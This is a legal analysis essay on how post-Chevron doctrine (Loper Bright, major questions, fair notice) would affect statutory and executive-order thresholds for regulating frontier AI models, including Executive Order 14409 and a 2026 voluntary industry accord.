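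Chief Justice John Roberts described the two-step *Chevron* method in the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). At step one, a court used the ordinary tools of interpretation to see whether Congress had settled the precise question. If it had, the agency's view didn't matter. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court moved to step two, which decided *Chevron* itself in the agency's favor. There the court had to accept any permissible agency reading, even one the judges would not have chosen.

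Courts justified Chevron deference by presuming that when Congress leaves a gap in a statute, it wants the agency in charge to fill it. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) identifies two assumptions supporting this presumption: agencies know more about their subjects than judges do, and they answer to an elected president.

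Under *Chevron*, an agency could also reverse its reading of a statute and still win in court. At oral argument in *Relentless v. Department of Commerce* (2024), the companion case to *Loper Bright*, Justice Neil Gorsuch complained that successive administrations had reversed each other on broadband rules under the same statute. One Secretary of Commerce could similarly have read a capability threshold of "high levels of performance" to cover five models and the next to cover none, and a court might have had to accept both readings.

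### The court's own best reading

*Loper Bright* concerned a rule that made certain American herring boats pay for federal observers. Federal law lets the National Marine Fisheries Service put observers on fishing vessels and requires some vessels, such as foreign ones, to pay for them. The statute did not mention payment by the herring boats, but the Service decided that they had to pay too. Lower courts upheld the rule under *Chevron*. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, with three justices dissenting, and sent the cases back.

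Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how courts review federal agencies. It requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law", and he saw no exception for ambiguous ones. Ambiguity may only mean that Congress wrote carelessly or never thought of the question. Courts routinely resolve unclear statutes in cases with no agency involved, and Roberts wanted them to do the same when an agency is involved. He wrote that if a reading "is not the best, it is not permissible", even when it is the agency's.

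Judges may still consider an agency's views. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the weight they give those views, usually called *Skidmore* respect, depends on how thorough and well reasoned the views are and whether the agency has been consistent. At the *Relentless* argument, Gorsuch asked how this differed from *Chevron* and answered, "Who decides?" Under *Skidmore* the judge decides, so an agency that fails to persuade the judge loses.

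*Skidmore* respect is a poor fit for capability thresholds in one way. Roberts considered an agency's reading especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the statute and has kept it since. An agency that regulates AI would have to revise its definition repeatedly to keep up with the technology, and each revision would make its reading look less settled. But Roberts also gave weight to readings that rest on facts within the agency's expertise, which should help an agency that can point to test results.

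A statute can also give the agency a choice, and then the best reading is that the agency decides. Roberts gave these examples:

- **A power to define a term.** Companies must report nuclear equipment with a defect that "could create a substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations" of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.
- **A power to "fill up the details"** of a scheme that Congress has laid out.
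- **A power limited by a flexible word**, such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

When a statute gives an agency discretion, the court decides the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency stayed within them and gave sensible reasons. Sohoni, in *Chevron's Legacy*, notes that none of the statutes Chief Justice Roberts cited used special wording to grant discretion, and that courts must uphold what an agency does within it.

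The nuclear example is close to what an AI statute might contain. "Substantial safety hazard" is no more precise than "serious risk", but the words after it give the agency the job of defining it. Without similar words in an AI statute, an agency would have to argue that "serious risk" is itself a flexible phrase like "appropriate". That argument looks weak, because "appropriate" describes what the agency may do, while "serious risk", in a definition of covered models, describes the models.

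### Kagan's warning about AI

Justice Elena Kagan used AI as an example twice. At argument in January 2024, she asked the lawyers to imagine that Congress had passed an AI statute. She said the statute would have gaps because Congress could not foresee what would happen in the field, and she thought Congress would want people who understood AI to fill them. *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock, 2024) quotes her concern that the government be able to "capture the opportunities, but also meet the challenges" of the technology. In her dissent that June, she listed "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" among the questions on which courts would now "play a commanding role."

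The most relevant example for AI capability thresholds in Justice Kagan's Loper Bright dissent is a law that ordered agencies to reduce aircraft noise over the Grand Canyon enough to provide for "substantial restoration of the natural quiet". Someone had to decide how much noise is compatible with natural quiet, how much of the park must be that quiet, and for how many hours a day. A dictionary does little to settle these questions. Wording about AI capabilities leaves the same kind of gap because it names a quality without specifying how much of it is required.

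Roberts answered that courts dealt with technical statutes long before 1984, and that judges can learn the subject from the parties and from amicus briefs. That answer is fair when the difficulty is technical vocabulary, but it is less convincing in the Grand Canyon example, where a judge could fully understand acoustics and still have no legal reason to prefer twelve quiet hours to ten.

Before the ruling, Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, expected that the loss of *Chevron* might do more harm in AI than in other fields, because courts had deferred most where technology was complex and changing fast. But he also noted that Congress could explicitly give an agency discretion to define "frontier model". The institute's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* makes the same point after the ruling, and concludes that Kagan "probably somewhat overstates" the ruling's significance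 for AI. If Congress gave an agency an instruction like the one in Executive Order 14110, the agency could still write the definition.

That seems right for new statutes, but Kagan's warning has more force for old ones. Bullock's example is the Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", words Congress wrote in 1938, when it could not have had AI in mind. Congress has yet to pass a frontier AI law, so an agency that wanted to act now would have to use statutes like this. Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* also raises the possibility that agencies will avoid the courts by steering companies through guidance and email, which are harder to challenge than a rule.

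### How often agencies lose

*The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig 2025) reports that courts cited *Loper Bright* more than 400 times in its first six months, nearly twice the average rate at which they had cited *Chevron*. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm 2026) gives the most detailed count of results, covering 91 lower-court rulings from the first 14 months. It was written for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favors regulation. It counts a ruling as a "win" for the agency if the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, even if the court struck down the rule for another reason.

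| How the court resolved the question | Rulings | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling under *Chevron* settled it | 5 | 5 |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 |
| The court chose the best reading | 49 | 27 |
| **Total** | **91** | **52** |

Overall, agencies won 57 percent of the time. An earlier study that Goodwin and Holm cite put the rate at 77 percent under *Chevron* and 56 percent under *Skidmore*. *Skidmore* made little difference to the new results. Courts used some part of it in 15 of the 49 best-reading cases, and agencies won 8 of those 15.

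The 16 out of 18 result is probably strong support for writing an express power into an AI statute, but it exaggerates the effect. A judge who finds that Congress left the choice to the agency has already decided most of the case, and a judge inclined to uphold a rule may be more likely to find such a power. The same problem affects the 19 "unambiguous" statutes, since judges often call a statute clear when they are about to reject the other side's reading.

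Win rates are a poor measure of deference. In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz (2026) used language models to analyze about 500,000 published federal rulings going back to 1875. He found no consistent link between how deferential the legal rule was and how often agencies won, including when *Chevron* was decided. One explanation is that when courts are lenient, agencies try bolder readings of statutes and lose some of those cases, so the win rate stays about the same. Another is that busy judges tend to side with agencies in routine cases, whatever the rule, and can avoid applying it in the few cases they care about. His results do not cover the period since *Loper Bright*.

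Other evidence on that period is thinner and mixed. *How the Overturning of Chevron Affected Government Agencies*, a study of 173 federal cases, found that agencies' win rate rose by 8.5 percent. An attorney at the Justice Department, which defends those agencies in court, said in January 2026 that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes (Lucero 2026, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*). In *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), the Americans for Prosperity Foundation accepts Goodwin and Holm's lower rate and welcomes it, arguing that *Chevron* had encouraged agencies to exceed their powers.

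I think agencies lose somewhat more often than they did under *Chevron*, but far from always. These counts can't include the rules that agencies decided not to write because they expected to lose.

### When a motor is small

The Fourth Circuit's *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. United States Department of Energy* (2011) shows what the change means for a technical definition. Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for any "small electric motor", which it defined as a certain type of general purpose motor with a "two-digit frame number" under a 1987 industry standard. The manufacturers' association that brought the case had published that standard, so the dispute was partly about what its own publication meant.

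A motor's frame number is sixteen times the height of its shaft above its feet in inches, so a motor in frame 56, the largest in the series, has a shaft height of three and a half inches. The Department's rule covered motors in these frames from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The association objected that the publication's performance tables counted motors as small only up to 1 horsepower, or less for some designs. The Department replied that the definition had no horsepower limit, and that manufacturers advertised 3-horsepower motors in these frames as "general purpose" in their catalogs.

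Two of the three judges upheld the rule under *Chevron*. They asked only whether the Department's reading was a permissible one.

Today the judges would have to choose between the readings. The Department could argue that Congress measured size by the frame, the only measurement in the definition's text. The association could argue that "general purpose" incorporates the publication's performance requirements, which have no ratings for small motors above 1 horsepower. *Skidmore* wouldn't settle the question, because the Department's record was mixed. In 2006 it had described the two-digit frames as running up to 3 horsepower, but a 2007 document noted that the publication identified small induction motors as those of up to 1 horsepower.

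Bullock thinks suits like this one are now more likely to succeed. I would still give the Department a decent chance, but it could no longer win with the second-best reading. Both sides agreed that if the few large motors in dispute fell outside the definition, the whole rule had to be struck down, because the Department had counted them when it calculated the energy savings. An agency that set its AI threshold slightly too low could lose its whole rule in the same way.

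This rule may be safe, because Roberts wrote that earlier decisions upholding specific agency actions under *Chevron* remain good law. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation points out, however, that he left it unclear whether this includes appeals court decisions.

### A federal version of SB 1047's performance clause

Suppose Congress copied the "similar or greater performance" clause from the May 2024 version of California's SB 1047, which covered any model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to match a model trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations. In 2028 the Department of Commerce finds that better algorithms have cut the necessary compute by four fifths, and issues a rule that covers every model trained with more than 2 × 10^25 operations. A company that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations sues.

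Commerce would probably have won under *Chevron*. A court would have found the clause ambiguous because of its gaps and asked whether the Department's choices of benchmarks and margin were reasonable.

If the statute gives Commerce no power to define the clause, the Department could argue that Congress must have meant someone to turn the clause into a number each year. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes this argument as uncertain, and more likely to fail now than under *Chevron*. A general power to issue rules might not be enough. A speaker quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* said that such a grant "in and of itself, is not going to be sufficient to trigger deference".

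If the argument fails, the judge has to decide what "similar" means. In the earlier example, the new model's average score was close to the reference model's, but the new model scored much lower on two of the three tests. The judge would have to choose between comparing averages and comparing each test, and the text gives little guidance. Commerce could explain why engineers prefer one method, and a sensible judge would consider that explanation, but the company's experts would be equally free to argue against it.

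The company would do better to challenge that choice than the Department's arithmetic. The amount of compute needed to reach a given score in 2028 is a question of fact, and an agency that has studied many models should be hard to prove wrong on it.

If the statute instead covered models with similar performance "as the Secretary defines by regulation", the company's position would be much worse. The court would ask whether the definition fell within the power the statute gave Commerce and whether Commerce had explained it. It would very likely uphold either a definition that compared averages or one that compared results on each test.

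The power to define "similar performance" would still have limits. Suppose developers learn to make small models very capable by training them on the output of large ones, using only 10^24 operations, and Commerce responds by covering any model that scores above 60 percent, however it was trained. The clause covers models because of the *quantity of compute* used to train them, and the power doesn't obviously allow the Department to drop that condition. *Legal Considerations* similarly warns that a power to update compute figures might not let an agency respond to a breakthrough that has little to do with compute. A broader power would avoid this problem but would come closer to the constitutional limit on delegation.

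### Meaning, fact and policy

*Loper Bright* concerns how courts review an agency's interpretation of a statute, and only some of an agency's decisions about a model are interpretations. Suppose a federal law covers models that "substantially lower the barrier" to biological weapons for non-experts, and lets Commerce impose "appropriate" safeguards on them. A dispute under this law could be about the meaning of the words, the facts about the model, or the choice of safeguards, and courts would treat each differently.

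Whether "substantially" refers to the percentage-point gain in novices' success or to the relative gain is a question about meaning. The court decides it.

Courts still defer to agencies on questions of fact, such as how much the model helps novices. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld, without dissent, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption for licensing purposes that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment, although nobody had yet built a permanent storage facility. The Court said that judges should generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". A forecast of what novices could do with a new model fits that description well.

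The Americans for Prosperity Foundation questions whether *Baltimore Gas* is compatible with *Loper Bright*. The Supreme Court evidently thinks it is, since it cited both in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). An appeals court had rejected an environmental review of an 88-mile railroad in Utah because the review covered too little of the oil drilling and refining the line would encourage. The justices reversed without dissent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained that courts read statutes for themselves but owe substantial deference to an agency's factual judgments and its choices about how far to take a study.

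Courts' deference to agencies on facts has limits. In the imaginary trial with 80 novices, much of the 15-point gain could have been luck, so a court could call it unreasonable for Commerce to find, on that evidence alone, that the model definitely helps. If the trial had 4,000 people in each group, a developer would have little hope of overturning that finding.

The choice of safeguards is a policy decision. Commerce might require tight security for model weights, a delay before release or just a report, and the word "appropriate" permits any of them. The court would ask whether the Department considered the relevant matters and explained its choice. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Chevron* never governed this kind of decision, so overruling it does not change how courts review the choice.

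The hard case is whether a gain of exactly 15 points is "substantial". People may agree on the measurement and on what the word means, yet disagree about whether the word applies to that gain. In the 1940s the Supreme Court sometimes deferred to agencies on such questions, for example when a labor board decided that newsboys were "employees" of the publisher whose papers they sold. Roberts described those rulings as closely tied to the facts and said the Court had not followed them consistently. Kagan thought it made no sense to separate such rulings from legal interpretation, because deciding whether newsboys are employees means deciding what "employee" covers. At oral argument, Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked where the line between law and policy fell, using the example of whether a product is a drug or a dietary supplement.

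Most disputes over capability thresholds will mix law and fact in this way, so for AI this point matters more than the general statement that courts now decide the law. A developer will argue that the agency misread "substantial", and the agency will reply that it only found, as a fact, that the model qualifies. The outcome will depend largely on which description the judge accepts.

### What may readily be converted into a gun

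The Supreme Court has already interpreted one statute that defines a product partly by what someone could turn it into. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that "will or is designed to or may readily be converted to" fire a projectile by means of an explosive. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives issued a rule that applied that definition to kits for assembling a gun at home. If a kit counts as a firearm, the seller needs a license, the kit needs a serial number and the buyer needs a background check. Makers and sellers of kits challenged the whole rule.

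In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), seven justices upheld the Bureau's rule on gun kits. Gorsuch, writing for the majority, interpreted the Act himself instead of asking whether the Bureau's reading was reasonable, and concluded that it covers at least some kits. One kit, called "Buy Build Shoot", contained everything needed for a pistol, and a person new to it had put one together in 21 minutes with common tools and online videos. Gorsuch also relied on the Act's definition, which expressly includes starter guns. These fire blanks at races and need some work before they can fire a bullet, so he reasoned that Congress plainly meant to cover things that don't work as weapons yet.

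Executive Order 14110 covered models that "could be easily modified" to perform dangerous tasks, which is nearly the same idea. *VanDerStok* suggests that a court could easily apply such a phrase to an obvious case. If a hobbyist with a rented computer could strip a model's safeguards in an afternoon by following a public guide, the case would closely resemble that of the pistol built in 21 minutes. The evidence would also be of the same type, a timed test with an inexperienced person.

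The ruling is less helpful for borderline models. Because the challengers attacked the rule as a whole, the government needed only to show that the Act covered some kits. Gorsuch accepted that other kits might be too incomplete or too hard to assemble to be covered, and left those cases for later. The rule lists factors such as time, expertise, equipment and expense, but the justices didn't have to decide how many hours would be too many. The 2023 order also lacked an example like the Act's starter gun, which shows how easy a modification must be to count.

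The Bureau's views played a small part. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation reads the opinion as giving weight to long-standing and consistent agency practice because such practice helps show what the words originally meant, not out of general respect for expertise. If later courts follow that approach, a new AI agency will at first have very little practice to cite in support of its interpretations.

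### Fair notice when a court reads the statute

*Loper Bright* may also weaken a developer's claim that it had no warning. The reasoning comes from *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), a decision of the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. Hackers broke into the hotel company's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole payment data from more than 619,000 customers. The Federal Trade Commission sued, arguing that Wyndham's security was so poor that it was an "unfair" practice. Wyndham replied that the Commission had never told companies what security the law required.

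The judges explained that how much notice Wyndham was due depended on who was interpreting the statute. If a court defers to an agency's reading, a company has to obey that reading, so it is entitled to know it with "ascertainable certainty" before it is punished. But Wyndham had insisted that the Commission's views deserved no deference. The court was therefore reading an ordinary civil statute for itself, and Wyndham needed only fair warning that its conduct *could* fall within the statute. Wyndham had that warning, because it had allegedly used easily guessed passwords and hackers had then breached its systems repeatedly.

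Since *Loper Bright*, federal courts read nearly every statute this way. A developer that argues against deference, as most will, may therefore end up with the weaker notice standard. Suppose a federal law fines companies for failing to report models that give "substantial" help with weapons, and no agency has power to define the word. A developer whose model raised novices' success rate from 5 percent to 95 percent couldn't complain that nobody had published a cutoff. A developer whose model raised it from 20 to 35 percent would still have a serious argument, but it would have to be about the statute's words and not the lack of a published cutoff.

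If Congress gives an agency power to define the term, the stricter standard should apply again, because the agency's definition then has the force of law. Developers would be less likely to overturn the definition but would have a stronger right to know exactly what it is.

*Wyndham* binds only the federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands, and it came nine years before *Loper Bright*, so other courts may not take this view. They would also have to decide how to treat a developer that relied on agency guidance a court later rejected, a problem the Third Circuit did not face. Suppose Commerce publishes guidance that only a doubling of novices' success counts as substantial, a developer relies on it, and a court later decides that a gain of three quarters is enough. In principle the statute meant that all along, but a fine for the earlier conduct would still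 look very unfair. After *FCC v. Fox*, where the broadcasters had relied on the agency's older policy, the developer would have a good chance of avoiding the fine, although the guidance couldn't protect its next model.

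## Thresholds set by executive order without a new statute

A president who wants to set a capability threshold today has no frontier AI statute to rely on. The president can use a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose, as President Biden did in Executive Order 14110, or ask developers to cooperate, as President Trump did in Executive Order 14409. Biden's approach is open to challenge under the major questions doctrine. Trump's largely avoids that challenge, but it may leave developers with nothing to contest in court.

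### The major questions doctrine

The Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned limits on carbon dioxide from existing power plants. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to base such limits on the "best system of emission reduction" that had proved workable. In 2015 the agency concluded that making coal plants more efficient would achieve little because they already ran close to peak efficiency. It decided that the best system was mostly to shift electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. No existing coal plant could meet the resulting limits without cutting output, investing in cleaner generation or buying credits. The EPA projected that coal's share of American electricity would fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent in 2030.

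The word "system" could be read to cover all this, but the justices ruled 6–3 against the EPA. The majority wrote that in "extraordinary cases" the history, breadth and significance of a claimed power give courts reason to doubt that Congress granted it. In such cases the agency must point to "clear congressional authorization", not just a plausible reading of the text (reprinted in Barnett and Blackman, *Constitutional Law*, 2022).

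The Court had never used the doctrine's name before, as the Congressional Research Service (2022) notes, but the majority traced the idea through earlier cases. In those cases, the Court had ruled that the Food and Drug Administration could not use its power over "drugs" and "devices" to regulate tobacco, that health officials could not use a power to prevent the spread of disease to halt evictions nationwide, and that a power over workplace hazards did not support a vaccine-or-test rule for 84 million people.

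The doctrine affects only how courts read a statute, so Congress can restore a power by granting it more clearly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reports Justice Kagan's objection in *West Virginia* that Congress had worded the Clean Air Act broadly because a rigid law would soon have become obsolete. She later made a similar point about AI at oral argument in *Relentless*.

### What the tariff case added

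In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The act lets the president "regulate" importation, among other things, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. The tariffs applied to goods from every trading partner and at one point reached 145 percent on most Chinese goods.

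Six justices held that the Act authorizes no tariffs, and their shared reasoning was fairly ordinary. The Act lists nine verbs but never mentions tariffs or duties, and the government could not identify another statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax.

Only three of the six justices in the majority, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the usual tools of interpretation were enough, and Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes the Court as split into three camps. Roberts's discussion of the doctrine therefore lacks a majority, but the doctrine itself still has the support of the majority opinion in *West Virginia*.

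His remarks on emergencies and foreign affairs would both matter in an AI case. He rejected an exception to the doctrine for emergency statutes, so a president could not avoid it by declaring an AI emergency. He was more cautious about foreign affairs, writing that Congress may well intend to give presidents flexibility there, but that the power to impose tariffs in peacetime belongs to Congress alone.

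The government had conceded that last point, and Lawfare considers the concession the basis for the ruling. A president who restricted foreign access to American models would not have to concede as much, because presidents have some foreign affairs powers of their own. The three dissenters would also have recognized a foreign affairs exception. An order forbidding an American company to sell a model to American customers would be much harder to defend. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court refused to let President Truman seize steel mills during the Korean War without a statute.

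The justices also disagree about how clear an authorization must be. Barrett asks how a reasonable reader would understand the statute in context, while Gorsuch wants a stricter rule that protects Congress's power. According to Notice & Comment, the tariff opinions suggest that a majority, and perhaps every justice except Gorsuch, prefers Barrett's approach. If so, a statute might cover AI without mentioning it, provided the surrounding provisions made that reading natural.

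### Reports under the Defense Production Act

Executive Order 14110 based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which is best known for letting presidents put military orders ahead of civilian ones. The Act also lets the government demand information for administering it and for studying whether American industry can support national defense.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security relied on that power to collect information when it proposed a rule in September 2024. The rule would have required companies to report every quarter if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report.

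Opponents argued that Congress had passed the Act to keep factories supplying the military, not to let the government supervise the safety of commercial software. The government has long used the Act to survey defense suppliers, but a permanent duty on one civilian industry to hand over its safety test results was new, and courts count novelty against an agency in major questions cases. But the Act explicitly lets the government ask for information, and a model that can find and exploit software flaws has obvious military uses.

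The reporting rule would probably have survived a major questions challenge, mainly because it required so little. A company that filed its reports could still train and release any model, whereas the EPA's limits would have forced dozens of plants to close. The opponents' best argument was about safety tests, and a court might have accepted it while still allowing Commerce to ask about computing clusters and training plans. A rule that used the same Act to ban the release of dangerous models would have been much less likely to survive, because banning a product goes far beyond collecting information about it.

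No court had to decide the question because Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. If Commerce had issued a final rule, the new administration would normally have needed another rulemaking to remove it.

### Replacing a compute threshold with a capability threshold

An agency acting under an AI statute could still face a major questions challenge if it later changed the kind of threshold it used. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical in which Congress requires licenses for frontier models and tells the Bureau of Industry and Security to define, and regularly update, the "technical conditions" that make a model a frontier model. The Bureau starts with a compute threshold. Ten years later, developers invent a new kind of system that reaches the frontier with relatively little training compute, and the Bureau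 adds a capability threshold to cover it.

The paper suggests that if a developer of the new systems sued, a court with deregulatory leanings might side with the developer, reasoning that a broad power to define a term does not clearly authorize a larger licensing scheme based on less objective criteria.

Agencies already have reasons to want such a change. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine several ways around training compute thresholds, including fine-tuning an existing model, training a new model on an older one's output, enlarging an existing model, and using more computation when the model answers questions. Each can make a model more capable than a regulator would expect from the compute it counts.

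The developer's argument somewhat resembles *West Virginia*, where the EPA also kept to the words of its statute while changing the kind of measure it used. But the Bureau's position would be considerably better than the EPA's, because Congress itself chose to require licenses and told the agency to keep the definition current. A reasonable reader would expect those updates to follow the technology.

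The Bureau would have the most difficulty with the word "technical". A score of 70 percent on a named test is clearly a technical condition, but it is much less clear that "substantially helps non-experts" is one. The number of new licensees would also matter. If the compute threshold covered six companies and the new rule covered 600, most of them startups, the rule would resemble the EPA reading that the Court rejected in *Utility Air*, which would have extended the agency's permit rules to millions of small sources such as hotels and office buildings.

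The consequences of meeting a threshold matter as much as how it is defined. The Institute for Law & AI writes that defining frontier AI could plausibly be a major question "in certain regulatory contexts", and a license requirement is more likely to raise one than a reporting requirement. The same threshold might therefore be lawful in a reporting rule and unlawful in a licensing rule, even if both relied on the same general wording.

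### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on June 2, 2026. The order cites the president's authority under the Constitution and laws of the United States as its basis, but no particular statute. It gave officials 60 days to complete two tasks.

They first had to create a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, makes the determination after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray considers it notable that this job went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

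Coverage under the order therefore depends on capability alone, not on compute or revenue, but the order's subject is much narrower than the Biden order's. It would not cover a model that could teach a novice to make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

The second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework allows a developer to ask the government whether a model in development qualifies as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

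The 30-day period comes before release to those partners, not to the public. If a developer planned to give a model to hospitals and banks on April 1, officials could have it from March 2. The order sets no date for general release, so the public might wait considerably longer than a month.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so an official could not cite Section 3 as authority to block a release. But this clause limits only how Section 3 is read. It does not stop the administration from using another law, and Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact.

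### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework on time but has kept it secret. On August 3, an official confirmed that it was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director described the agency's key role in the testing program but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

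Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued to enforce its Freedom of Information Act request for information about the framework, according to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government responded with 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

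CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House had still not released its framework for testing AI models (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The White House had not released it by October 13, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions*, and does not appear to have done so since. Conner's questions include which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

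The secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Companies that have read the rules can prepare a model for review while it is still in training, which gives them an advantage over rivals that can only ask about the rules and may not know that asking is worthwhile.

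### Why critics call it licensing

Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system", and Marcus likewise argues that Trump is regulating AI while claiming to oppose regulation. Both base their case less on the order's text than on the government's behavior.

In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies and organizations could use the latest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. CNBC's report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), adds that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict its release of GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' releases. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with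 advanced cyber capabilities, but it does not identify the legal basis for that demand.

Ropes & Gray explains that even without such demands, people start to treat a voluntary scheme as the normal standard of care when most large developers take part. A company that stays out may then face informal pressure or damage to its reputation.

In law, a license requirement makes it illegal to act without permission. Executive Order 14409 does not do this, so a developer that ignored the framework and released its model would not violate the order. But the critics are right that a request can work much like a requirement when the government making it is also a customer and has other ways to pressure a company. The Anthropic episode is the best evidence for their view, since the Congressional Research Service describes it as a requirement rather than a request.

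### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, the administration added a second voluntary arrangement, a nonbinding accord with six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The White House announced the dates in early December, after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force.

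| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

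The companies have no deadline for their auditors to finish any work. The commitments also need no capability threshold, because they apply to the companies that signed, whatever their models can do. This makes it very clear who is covered, but a company that has not signed is not bound by them, even if it builds a more dangerous model.

### What a court could review

The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets courts review only an agency's final action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency must have finished deciding, and its decision must determine someone's rights or obligations or have legal consequences. An NSA designation might well meet the first condition but would probably fail the second, because a developer whose model is "covered" has no new legal duty and can decline to take part.

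That could change if the designation started to matter elsewhere. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes Co.* (2016), the Corps found that a peat company's land contained protected waters. The finding imposed no fine and ordered nothing, but the company could sue because the opposite finding would have protected it from government enforcement for five years. If a federal agency refused to buy covered models that had not been through the 30-day review, the designation would similarly have consequences a court could recognize.

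Under section 5(c), the order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer cannot sue under it if officials keep its model for 45 days instead of 30. But this disclaimer cannot remove the developer's rights under a statute or the Constitution. If an official threatened to punish a company for releasing a model, the company could argue that the scheme was voluntary in name only and that the official had no legal authority to demand that it withhold the model.

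To win that argument, a company would have to prove that the government threatened it, not just that the request was hard to refuse. Few companies would want to make the argument. A developer with government contracts may prefer a month's delay to suing its customer.

Outsiders can instead use the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request records and sue if an agency wrongly withholds them. Protect Democracy therefore did not need to show that the framework bound anyone. But a court in such a case decides only which records the government must release, and the Act exempts properly classified material. The accord's promises might also have some legal force through consumer protection law. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its models when none had, the Federal Trade Commission could treat that as deception.

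### Fair notice and a secret threshold

Suppose Congress made the framework mandatory and set a fine for any developer that released a covered frontier model without giving the government 30 days' access. The law would have no major questions problem, because Congress would have expressly authorized the requirement. But suppose also that the threshold stayed secret, and that the NSA classified a model as covered if it could break into 40 of the agency's 100 test networks.

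A developer whose model breaks into 55 of 100 networks in its own tests can't tell whether the model is covered, because the NSA's test networks may be much harder to break into. The contractors in *Connally* could at least see the wages, though they did not know which one to match. Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the classified criteria, and that the public will be unable to comment on them. This is an inconvenience while the scheme is voluntary, but it would be a serious due process problem if a fine were attached, particularly if courts followed *Wyndham* and required "ascertainable certainty" about a standard that an agency sets with the force of law.

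The government could solve most of this without publishing the test if the law imposed a duty on a developer only once the NSA notified it that a particular model was covered. The order already lets developers ask whether a model is covered, as Flipside's owner could ask the village attorney about roach clips. A binding scheme would also need a deadline for the answer, which the order lacks. A developer told in March that its model was not covered should not face a fine because the NSA lowered the threshold in June, and *FCC v. Fox* strongly supports that protection.

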